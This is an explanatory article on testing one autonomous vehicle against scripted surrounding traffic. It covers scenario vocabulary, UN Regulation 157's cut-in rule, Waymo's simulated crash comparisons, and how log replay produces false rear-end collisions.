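# Testing one autonomous vehicle against scripted traffic: what it can and cannot establish

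## What happens in a test of one vehicle against scripted traffic?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, taxi or truck that drives itself, using hardware and software called an automated driving system. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in computer simulation. In most of these tests, the tester places a single vehicle in a prepared traffic situation, moves the surrounding road users according to a script, and judges how that vehicle drove. *A Survey of Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2024) calls the simulated form, scenario-based testing, the most widely used approach in the field. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) explains that it gained ground because the older practice of counting kilometres requires impractical distances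 once a human driver no longer supervises.

### The vocabulary

The vehicle being tested is called the *ego vehicle*. Having only one is a convention. The glossary of OpenSCENARIO, a file format for traffic situations that the standards body ASAM publishes, allows "zero, one, or multiple Ego vehicles" in a scenario. Much of the literature calls the other vehicles non-player characters (NPCs), a term from video games.

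A *scene* is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it at one instant. *SafePlanner* (2026) represents it as a set containing the state of the ego vehicle, the static objects and the moving objects. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes that unfolds as the ego vehicle and other road users move.

A *test case* is what the tester fixes in advance, namely the ego vehicle's starting state and the behaviour of other road users. Neurohr and colleagues, however, follow the international safety standard ISO/PAS 21448, which defines a test case as a scenario together with its pass and fail criteria. Practitioners also call the file they load into the simulator a "scenario", although it does not specify how the ego vehicle will drive.

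The *oracle* is the rule or program that determines whether a run passed or failed. It is separate from the script. OpenSCENARIO explicitly excludes test verdicts from its scope, so two testers can run the same file with different oracles and get opposite results.

### One cut-in, from start to verdict

ASAM's user guide contains a worked example of a cut-in, in which one car moves into another's lane directly ahead of it. The ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h in the right lane of a straight highway with two lanes. A lead car drives 84 m ahead of it in the same lane at the same speed. An overtaking car starts 100 m behind in the left lane, at 110 km/h.

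The simulator then advances in small steps, commonly a tenth of a second each. At each step the driving system receives the current situation and steers, brakes or accelerates, and the simulator computes every vehicle's next position. The overtaking car is 10 km/h faster than the ego vehicle, so it gains 2.8 m every second. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the overtaking car takes about 43 seconds, or some 430 steps, to close the 100 m gap and pull 20 m ahead. During that time the ego vehicle only has to stay in its lane and keep its distance.

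When the gap reaches 20 m, the script moves the overtaking car into the right lane along a prescribed trajectory. The ego vehicle is then about 0.7 seconds behind it, and a careful driver would ease off. This is a mild cut-in, because the gap grows even if the ego vehicle doesn't slow down, as long as the overtaking car keeps its higher speed.

*ADReFT* (2025) describes a typical simulator run as ending when the ego vehicle reaches its destination or commits a violation such as a collision. The simulator then returns the result. The oracle determines what counts as a failure. The simplest oracle counts any collision, and a stricter one also counts breaches of traffic law.

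Other oracles first determine which vehicle was responsible for a collision. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a crash counts against a vehicle if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and it was moving towards that vehicle. Under this rule, an ego vehicle would fail if it ran into the back of the overtaking car, but not if a badly timed script steered the overtaking car into its rear door. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, instead requires the system to avoid any collision that is "reasonably preventable". As de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) explain in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, this is judged against the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver.

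Testers seldom stop at one run. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scenario. A *functional* scenario is described in ordinary language ("a faster car cuts in"), a *logical* scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a *concrete* scenario gives a single value for each. BMW's *OSC ALKS scenarios*, a public collection of files, illustrate the move from one level to the next. Regulation 157 describes its lane-keeping tests only in words. BMW turned them into 15 concrete scenarios and added a variation file to each, from which a generator can produce many more.

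The chosen values determine how demanding the test is. Suppose that in one variant the other car moves across at only 60 km/h, so the ego vehicle closes on it at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² removes that difference in speed within about 10 m, before any allowance for reaction time. The software has a chance of avoiding a crash if the gap is 20 m, but no software could prevent one by braking if the gap is 8 m. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, accordingly sort test cases into normal ones, critical ones that push the vehicle to its limits but leave it a safe way out, and accidental ones that deliberately put it in abnormal situations.

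After each verdict, the tester loads the next test case and the ego vehicle starts afresh. *Sequential testing* means running one ego vehicle through one scenario after another. It is unrelated to the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure for deciding when to stop collecting data.

### The formal picture

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the whole procedure with two functions. Let q(i) be the state of the ego vehicle at step i, meaning its position, its speed and whatever else is relevant, and let s(i) be the state of all the moving objects around it. Then

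q(i+1) = f(q(i), s(i))

s(i+1) = g(q(i), s(i))

The function f stands for the ego vehicle with its entire driving system. The tester does not know f, and each run reveals its values along only one path. The function g stands for everyone else on the road, and the tester chooses g. In general, g takes q as an input because other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, for example by braking when it pulls out or closing up when it hesitates.

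Scripted traffic drops q from g, which leaves

s(i+1) = g(s(i))

The starting point s(0) now determines the whole sequence s(0), s(1), …, s(n), so the tester can write it down before the ego vehicle moves. A test case is the list (q(0), s(0), …, s(n)). The driving system produces the ego vehicle's states q(1), …, q(n), and the q and s sequences together form the scenario. The run succeeds if every state satisfies the tested properties, such as the absence of collisions, and the ego vehicle's last state is in a set of target states.

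If the tester drops q from g, two versions of the driving software meet exactly the same traffic, so any difference between the runs comes from the software or from randomness within it. If q stays in g, the tester can fix only the starting states and g itself. The later traffic then depends on how the tested vehicle drives, so a more timid version of the software will meet different traffic from a bolder one.

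### Six ways to move the surrounding traffic

Between a rigid script and ordinary human drivers lie several intermediate arrangements, which leave the tester with different amounts of control.

| Surrounding traffic | What its next state depends on | What the tester controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trajectory | Its own state and the clock | Every position and speed, from the first step to the last |
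| Log replay | A recording of real driving | The choice of recording |
| Trigger-based script | Its own state, and the ego vehicle's state where a condition refers to it | The manoeuvre and the condition that starts it |
| Reactive model | Its own state, the ego vehicle and its other neighbours | The starting states, and the model with its settings |
| Copies of the software under test | Whatever each copy perceives and plans | The starting states and destinations |
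| Real people | Their own judgement | The ego vehicle's route, and the time and place |

Fixed trajectories suit automatic search because a program can treat them as data. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) encodes each surrounding vehicle as two lists, which give its speed and its manoeuvre (straight on, one lane left or one lane right) at every second. A search algorithm alters the lists to cause trouble for the ego vehicle, whose software it cannot change. In *Drivora* (2026), a testing platform, the other vehicle changes lanes by following a series of waypoints, and the scenario file also sets the ego vehicle's route and start time and the phases of the traffic lights.

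Log replay uses the trajectories from a recorded drive, with the ego vehicle replacing the car that made the recording. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes its simulator as moving the other vehicles along their recorded paths regardless of what the ego vehicle does. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) notes that replay is closest to real driving when the ego vehicle exactly repeats the recorded drive. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recording car did, or changes lane, the other cars carry on as if it were still where the recording car had been.

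Testers accept that scripted traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle because, with reactive traffic, the results would depend on both the vehicle's performance and the accuracy of the traffic model. For this reason, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model among reactive vehicles but tests it against log replay.

Triggers put a little of q back into g. In the cut-in above, the overtaking car waits until it is 20 m past the ego vehicle, so an ego vehicle that sped up to 110 km/h would never experience the cut-in. In another example in ASAM's guide, two cars approach an intersection at right angles. When they are less than 70 m apart, the crossing car starts adjusting its speed to reach its mark at the same moment as the ego vehicle. It responds to the ego vehicle only to make the conflict happen, and nothing in the script makes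 it give way. For the purposes of the test, it is as scripted as a car on a fixed trajectory, because it does nothing to avoid a crash.

A reactive model computes each vehicle's next move from the situation around it. The usual rule-based example, the intelligent driver model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. The benchmark *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces that rule with a model learned from data. The planner under test drives one vehicle in each scene and the learned model moves the rest, and all of them are updated ten times a second. Wang and colleagues consider such traffic closer to the real world, but they also find it harder to interpret and think it takes more resources to produce.

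The tester can also run the software under test in several vehicles at once, which makes the run a multi-vehicle test. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which an autonomous vehicle avoids a pre-programmed car. When a second autonomous vehicle replaces that car, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each adjusts its path in response to the other. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that software can pass a test against scripted traffic and still fail when other vehicles run the same software.

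### Road, track and simulation

Li and colleagues rank public roads, closed tracks and simulators by how much of g the tester can choose, from least to most. On a public road the other road users are real people, and the tester decides little beyond the route. Dangerous situations are also rare there, so most of the distance driven yields no information about them. On a closed track the tester can script the surrounding vehicles' behaviour and repeat a manoeuvre. A simulator also lets the tester control the map and the weather, and create situations too dangerous to stage with real cars.

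Simulation gives testers control but makes their results depend on models. A simulated crash is evidence about the real vehicle only if the simulation is valid, and Neurohr and colleagues point out that testing in a simulator cannot reveal a danger whose causes the models leave out.

Regulators therefore assign different tests to different places. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) puts the tests of cut-ins, lane keeping and following a lead vehicle on a track, and the tests of responses to road geometry and national traffic rules on the road. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the proposal before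 the forum that year would require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing.

### How the others move, and whose outcomes count

Discussions of these tests often conflate the choice of g, which determines how the surrounding vehicles move, with the choice of whose outcomes the oracle examines. *Ego-centred evaluation* judges only the ego vehicle's conduct and outcomes, such as whether it crashed, broke a rule or reached its destination. *Whole-scene evaluation* judges what happens to all road users, including crashes in which the ego vehicle is not hit.

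An evaluation can use reactive traffic and still score only one vehicle. In *nuPlan-R* every surrounding vehicle reacts, but the benchmark scores the planner that drives the ego vehicle. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) installs the driving software under test in every vehicle, or in about 30% of trips with a simple controller driving the rest. It measures efficiency, safety, stability and estimated energy use across all the traffic, including trips still waiting to enter the road network. In one task a car at the front slows sharply, and the benchmark adds up the speed lost by all the vehicles behind it. An ego-centred oracle that checked only for collisions would pass each of those vehicles, however long the queue.

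The two decisions are not fully independent. If g does not depend on q, the sequence s(0), …, s(n) is the same for every driving system that takes the test. Any quantity that depends on s alone, such as the delay of a car further back or a crash between two other cars, is therefore fixed before the run begins and cannot distinguish good driving from bad. The tester can judge only the ego vehicle's own path and its contacts with the others. To measure how the vehicle affects the people around it, the tester must make their motion depend on what it does. Even then, ASAM's cut-in would not show whether the ego vehicle delays traffic behind it, because both of the other cars are ahead of it once the overtaking car has passed.

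## Where did the method come from, and what has it shown?

Testing one vehicle against road users who do not react is older than automated driving. It developed with driver-assistance systems, especially automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to.

### Emergency braking on the test track

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives new cars safety ratings, and NHTSA, the US road safety agency, both publish procedures for such tests. In one Euro NCAP test, two parked cars hide a child-sized mannequin beside the road. As the tested car approaches, the mannequin runs out at a set speed, timed so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if the car didn't brake. The mannequin is soft enough to hit without damage, as is the Global Vehicle Target, a dummy car that represents other traffic. The procedure also fixes the tested car's path and speed and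 keeps the road's slope under 1%. With these conditions held constant, the tester measures only whether the car brakes, and how soon.

Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, classify this method as function-based testing, in which a standard sets a few fixed tests to confirm that a system performs its one function. They argue that it doesn't transfer to automated vehicles because nobody can list the functions such a vehicle needs in every conceivable situation.

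Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, put its automated driving system, the Waymo Driver, through some of the hardest Euro NCAP and NHTSA tests. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most of them the intended emergency never arose. In the child pedestrian test, the vehicle's sensors detected the mannequin before the parked cars hid it, and the vehicle slowed down in advance. It also slowed for the parked cars and for an intersection further along the track. To create the emergency, the testers added two more parked cars, blocked the view underneath them, covered the track's signs, and deleted a side road and a stop sign from the vehicle's map. In Euro NCAP's cut-in test, they shortened the gap from 7.5 m to 3 m. The vehicle avoided contact in every run.

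All five authors worked for Waymo. Their difficulty in staging the conflicts is more informative than the clean score. In an emergency-braking test, the tester scripts both parties to the conflict. An automated vehicle chooses its own speed and path, so the tester can script only the other party, and a cautious vehicle may never reach the point where the script is meant to surprise it.

### PEGASUS and the space of scenarios

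The German research project PEGASUS, which ran from 2016 to 2019, developed an alternative to short lists of fixed tests, concentrating on systems that drive themselves on motorways. Proving such a system by distance alone would take about 6.6 billion test kilometres, according to an estimate that Riedmaier and colleagues cite. The scenario-based approach leaves out the long stretches in which nothing happens and harmless events, such as a faster car cutting in far ahead. Testers run the remaining short situations, typically about ten seconds long, mostly in simulation.

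PEGASUS organised its collection by the functional, logical and concrete levels described in the previous section. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) set out these levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. PEGASUS also sorted scenario parameters into five layers: the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving and stationary objects, and the environment, including the weather.

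Neurohr and colleagues describe the levels mathematically. If a logical scenario has n parameters with ranges V₁, …, Vₙ, the set of all its variants is the product V₁ × … × Vₙ, and a concrete scenario is one point in that space. The variants of a cut-in described by the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's speed and the gap between them therefore form a three-dimensional box. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes 1,000 runs. Adding road curvature, rainfall and the sharpness of the lane change, again with ten values each, raises that to a million. Testers call this growth *parameter explosion*, and much of the later research concerns which points to test.

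The vocabulary remained in use after the project ended. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) use it with a fourth level, the *abstract* scenario, between the functional and logical ones. An abstract scenario states conditions that a program can check. In their overtaking example, one car must start 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane and finish 5 to 10 m in front of it, and the software works out trajectories that meet these conditions.

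### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 made scenarios like these part of vehicle approval. The lane keeping systems it covers drive the vehicle on a motorway but can prompt the driver to take back control. According to the United Nations treaty register, the regulation is dated 24 June 2020, entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021), and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

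The regulation concentrates on three motorway events. The vehicle ahead may brake, another car may cut in, or the vehicle ahead may *cut out*, leaving the lane and revealing a slower or stationary vehicle in front of it. For the braking case, the regulation sets minimum following distances. At 60 km/h, according to the copy of the text at Lexploria, a legal database, the ego vehicle must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead. From that distance it must avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the ego vehicle has 1.6 seconds to start braking.

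The cut-in rule takes more working out. It applies if the other car is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps its speed constant, and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The measurement takes place at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The ego vehicle must avoid a collision if, at that moment,

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

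Here v is the speed at which the ego vehicle is closing on the other car, and TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by v. Multiplying both sides by v turns the rule into a distance:

gap > v² / (2 × 6 m/s²) + v × 0.35 s

The v² term is the distance the ego vehicle gains on the other car while braking at 6 m/s² down to the other car's speed. The last term is the distance it gains during the 0.35-second delay before the brakes act. The required gap rises steeply with the closing speed.

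| Closing speed | Time to collision at the limit | Gap above which the system must avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |

In the previous section's example, the ego vehicle closed on the other car at 40 km/h. Under this rule, the system fails if it crashes from a gap of 20 m, but a crash from 8 m is not by itself a failure. The rule's first condition also makes the unresponsive road user part of the law, because the formula assumes a driver who cuts in and then neither speeds up nor moves back.

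Where the formulas do not apply, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation's guidance models this driver as taking 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaching a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. A later amendment added the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently as soon as a situation starts to look unsafe and harder as the danger grows. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that these two models determine which crashes count as preventable. Scripted traffic keeps the comparison fair because the model driver and the automated system meet exactly the same cut-in.

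### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo has published the most extensive results from such comparisons. The first study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), started from all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo's taxis then operated. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police files without knowing who would use the results or why. The study excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, or roads that were unmapped or too fast, leaving 72.

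The team then replaced the human drivers with the Waymo Driver, one at a time. In 52 simulations it replaced the *initiator*, the driver whose unexpected action led to the crash. In 39 it replaced the *responder*, who had to react to that action.

The difficulty from the test track returned here, since the Waymo Driver would not have driven at the original driver's speed and might have passed the site before or after the other vehicle. The team solved it by aligning the two vehicles in time:

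1. They worked out how the Waymo Driver would travel along the original route if the other vehicle were absent.
2. They shifted its timing so that its path met the other vehicle's path at the same place and moment.
3. They started the run early enough that the other vehicle was still beyond the range of its sensors, and let it drive normally.

The other vehicle followed its reconstructed course without braking or swerving, even where the real driver had tried to avoid the crash. The team ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

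As initiator, the Waymo Driver avoided all 52 crashes without needing an emergency manoeuvre. Most of the original initiators had run a red light, turned across oncoming traffic or drifted out of their lane, so software that obeys signals, waits for a gap and stays in its lane removes the cause of the crash. The responder role was a harder test of its reactions. In that role it avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%) and reduced the severity of four more (10%). In one of these four, another car turned left across its path, and the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%. The other three crashes (8%), in which another vehicle hit the Waymo Driver from behind, were unchanged.

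The fixed motion of the other vehicle probably made the responder results worse than they would have been on the road, because real drivers often brake before a crash. Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The reconstructions mostly left out uninvolved traffic, so the Waymo Driver had an empty neighbouring lane to swerve into and no passing lorry blocking its view. The sensor simulation reproduced average performance, not the times when sensors perform worse than usual. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the Waymo Driver avoided some of the intersection crashes by small margins, so slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome.

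The comparison also favored the software, because the police had reported many of the original drivers as impaired. The follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), used a stricter standard called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). This is a simulated human who is sober and always watching the danger. No real driver meets this standard, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

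The follow-up covered the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo Driver had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The Waymo Driver avoided 12 of those crashes, and the NIEON driver model avoided 10. The Waymo Driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the NIEON model. A difference of two crashes is too small to support a general rate, but it suggests that the software's reactions were at least comparable with an attentive person's.

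The design also leaves out the advantage the Waymo Driver gains by approaching conflicts cautiously. The NIEON driver starts each conflict at the Waymo Driver's own speed and position, so both benefit from that caution and the comparison measures only what happens afterwards. In the 2021 study the Waymo Driver avoided 20 of its 32 responder crashes without any emergency manoeuvre, often by slowing gradually. The follow-up does not count these as an advantage over the NIEON driver.

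### Thirteen thousand conflicts

Reconstructed crashes are too few to cover the situations a taxi might meet in a dense city. For its launches in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used a much larger set of over 13,000 scenarios, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The Waymo Driver was the responder in all of them. Of these scenarios, 48% involved a possible collision with a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% with a vehicle.

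Staff staged most of the scenarios on a closed track, acting out a conflict at a safe distance while a Waymo vehicle recorded it with its sensors. Engineers could then alter the recorded positions and speeds of the other road users until the situation required an emergency manoeuvre. Each new version of the software was tested against these prepared movements in simulation. For conflicts too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as high-speed ones, the team also simulated the sensor data. New scenarios for San Francisco included a pedestrian who breaks away from a crowd and another who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

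The NIEON driver again set the standard. Its response time is a straight-line function of how quickly the danger becomes apparent:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to the point at which it is unmistakable. Drivers respond faster to a car that swerves abruptly than to one that drifts slowly across, because the ramp-up time is shorter. Raising or lowering *a* is like choosing a slower or faster driver from the population. Waymo chose a lower value, and hence a faster driver, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and gives NIEON the best of the three outcomes, an advantage that real drivers do not have.

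To pass, the Waymo Driver had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. This applied to vehicles, to pedestrians and cyclists together, and to each of 35 narrower groups of similar conflicts, so that good results in one group could not hide bad ones in another. A collision between vehicles counted as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury reached 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other people outside a car. To check that results on the scenarios differed between better and worse drivers, Waymo varied NIEON's response time and added scenarios to any group in which the slower-responding and faster-responding versions failed about equally often.

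The Waymo Driver met the criteria in every group. Kusano and colleagues report no collision counts for either driver, so readers cannot tell how wide the margins were, and Waymo itself selected both the scenarios and the value of a. The evidence is still broad, and it shows that when a pedestrian steps out or a car pulls across as scripted, the software detects the hazard, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out in time, about as reliably as a model of an attentive human driver or better. Before each launch, Waymo staged about 70 of the scenarios on a track, with mannequins and the same software, and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track did.

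The results are not a crash rate, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often each occurs on the road. Waymo also excluded secondary crashes, such as a car hitting the Waymo Driver after it swerves into the next lane to avoid a cyclist, because counting them would require predicting how other drivers behave. The scenario collection was incomplete too. Waymo reviewed 419 collisions that its simulator predicted after safety drivers had taken over on the road, and 106 of them (25%) had no counterpart among the scenarios. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo then added scenarios to cover them.

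Both papers date from 2022, although the engineering society SAE International did not publish them until April 2026. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a new human model, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a careful driver revises beliefs about what others will do and then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down before a conflict begins, so testers could use it to examine whether a careful human would have got into the conflict at all. Waymo's announcement includes no new results comparing the Waymo Driver with ReD.

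The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. That record is consistent with the test results, but it cannot validate the tests separately from the road driving, hazard analysis and large-scale simulation that Waymo also relies on before it launches a service.

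### Comparing one release with the next

Repeatable traffic is useful for checking software changes, even when nobody needs a verdict on safety. Developers change their software constantly, and a change that improves one manoeuvre can spoil another. Software engineers therefore rerun *regression tests* after each change to see whether something that used to work has stopped working. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021), in *ViSTA*, built such tests into a framework for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They stored the path of every other road user in a file, so that each version of Apollo would meet the same movements.

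This kind of comparison also needs a measure of noise, because the same software can behave slightly differently from run to run. In Waymo's simulator, for example, messages between parts of the software can arrive in a different order. Kusano and colleagues ran the full set of tests about ten times with unchanged software. In 95% of comparisons, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios, and the score for serious-injury events by no more than 0.6%. A larger change between two releases probably comes from the new software.

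Waymo keeps a fixed set of scenarios for the same reason. A search program that generates new conflicts tailored to each version may find more failures, but two versions tested on different conflicts are hard to compare. Waymo uses other simulations to look for unfamiliar failures.

A change in the score still needs interpretation. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing ahead of the vehicle, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. The engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Because the pedestrian followed a scripted path, a vehicle that arrived later could hit someone it would otherwise have passed. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the group still met the criteria, made no further changes. The earlier braking also changed when the NIEON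 driver began its emergency manoeuvre, because that driver started from the speed and position the software had brought the vehicle to. The human standard therefore differed between the two releases, even though the pedestrians moved identically.

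## What does a script assume about other road users, and who is blamed when it is wrong?

Scripted road users move the same way whatever the ego vehicle does. In the earlier notation, the tester drops q from g. This is true by design in the simulator, but it becomes an assumption when somebody uses the result to predict how the ego vehicle would fare on a road, where other drivers can see it and usually adjust to it.

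For a verdict on one run to be sound, the script's assumptions about other road users only have to hold for the path the ego vehicle took, up to the moment of the verdict. A script can therefore be wrong about drivers in general and still give a sound verdict on a run where real drivers would have behaved as scripted.

### When the others have no reason to adjust

Some ordinary situations fit a script's assumption that other road users do not react to the ego vehicle. A child who runs out from behind parked cars cannot see the approaching vehicle, and a driver seldom changes speed because of the car behind. In the first second or so of a surprise, nobody has had time to react. Log replay is also accurate while the ego vehicle stays close to the recorded drive.

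Li and colleagues describe an *adverse scenario*, a situation testers can construct in which the ego vehicle has lower priority than any road user it conflicts with. The others only have to obey the rules of the road and need not take the ego vehicle's movement into account, so the tester can fix their paths in advance. For example, when the ego vehicle merges onto a main road, a car approaching along that road has the right of way and can hold a constant speed, while the ego vehicle must either fit in or wait. If the ego vehicle collides with another road user in such a scenario, it is at fault because it should have given way.

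The paper contradicts itself about which vehicle has priority. One sentence in its review of existing tools requires the ego vehicle always to have priority over the scripted vehicles, so that it is responsible for any accident. That cannot be right, because the scripted vehicles would then have to yield to the ego vehicle. Their movement would depend on its movement, and a collision would normally be their fault. The definition of an adverse scenario and the paper's conclusions both give the ego vehicle the lower priority, and the derivation works only with that ordering.

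Priority alone does not make a test fair. In the merge, suppose the ego vehicle approaches at 10 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 6 m/s², while the other car drives at the speed limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). If the ego vehicle starts 20 m from the merge point, it can either stop within 8.3 m or accelerate and reach the merge point in 1.7 seconds, ahead of any car that started more than about 24 m away.

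If it starts only 5 m from the merge point, it can no longer stop in time. It arrives after 0.48 seconds if it accelerates and after 0.61 seconds if it brakes. A car that started 7.5 m away arrives after 0.54 seconds, so the two collide whatever the software does. Li and colleagues therefore require the starting positions to leave the ego vehicle enough free space, and they calculate the hardest test case that still has a safe answer. For an ego vehicle that goes first, they derive two distances:

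- The approaching car must be at least as far away as it can travel, at the speed limit, in the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merge point.
- Any stationary vehicle beyond the merge point must be at least one braking distance away, measured from the speed that the ego vehicle has reached by then. In the 20 m case this speed is 13.4 m/s and the distance is 15 m.

The adverse condition can also lapse during a run. Once the ego vehicle has merged ahead of the other car, that car's driver has to keep a safe distance behind it. If the script still holds the car at constant speed, the car represents a driver who ignores the vehicle in front. This is one reason to keep such scenarios short, as Li and colleagues recommend.

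### A car behind that never brakes

The assumption fails most plainly for a car that follows the ego vehicle. Suppose both drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 m apart, and the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If the script holds the follower at 15 m/s, the gap after t seconds is

gap = 20 − ½ × 3 × t²

The follower hits the ego vehicle after about 3.65 seconds, at a closing speed of about 11 m/s. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to 4 m/s.

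Now suppose the follower's driver reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the ego vehicle. The car travels 15 m before it starts to brake, and its braking distance equals the ego vehicle's, so it uses 15 m of the 20 m gap and stops 5 m short. With equal braking, the driver avoids a crash by reacting within 1.33 seconds.

| Ego vehicle's braking | Scripted follower hits it after | Closing speed at impact | Final gap if the follower brakes equally hard after 1 s |
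|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 6.3 s | 6.3 m/s | 5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 3.65 s | 11 m/s | 5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.6 s | 15 m/s | 5 m |

The harder the ego vehicle brakes, the sooner and more violently the scripted vehicle hits it, although an attentive driver in the scripted vehicle's place would stop 5 m short every time. An oracle that counts any collision as a failure fails the ego vehicle in all three rows, and one that weighs severity gives the best score to the software that brakes least. These failures are *false rejections*, meaning that the ego vehicle should have passed.

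Excusing the ego vehicle whenever another car hits it from behind would also excuse crashes caused by needless braking. Real drivers sometimes look away for longer than 1.33 seconds, so a vehicle that brakes for no reason endangers the people behind it, even if the law blames them for the crash. A crash with a scripted follower doesn't show the tester whether the braking was needed, because the follower hits the ego vehicle either way.

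### The same drives under replay and with followers that brake

Li, Zhao and colleagues at Tongji University measured how much this matters in *AETHER* (November 2026). They built a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into three-dimensional scenes and computes the camera images and laser scans that the ego vehicle would receive if it left the recorded path. They tested four planners, which are neural networks that convert sensor data directly into a path to drive, using the published versions of UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion without changes.

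The comparison covered 656 pairs of runs on 55 recorded scenes held out for testing. Both runs in a pair began from the same state. In one, the other vehicles replayed the recording. In the other, each vehicle followed its recorded path and speed until the ego vehicle or another vehicle blocked it, then braked according to the intelligent driver model and afterwards returned to its recorded timetable. A collision counted against the planner unless the ego vehicle was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

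Under log replay, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault.

| Planner | At fault, log replay | At fault, reactive traffic | Not at fault, log replay | Not at fault, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
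| All four | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Of the 195, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed braking by the planner harder than 4 m/s². The planners had driven differently from the recorded driver, and the replayed car behind had carried on as recorded.

At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139. The increase is 4 per 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 fewer to 10 more, so it could be chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that log replay under-counts the collisions the ego vehicle causes, which the experiment doesn't settle. At-fault collisions did rise for all four planners, and a plausible reason is that an early crash from behind can keep a planner from reaching a mistake of its own.

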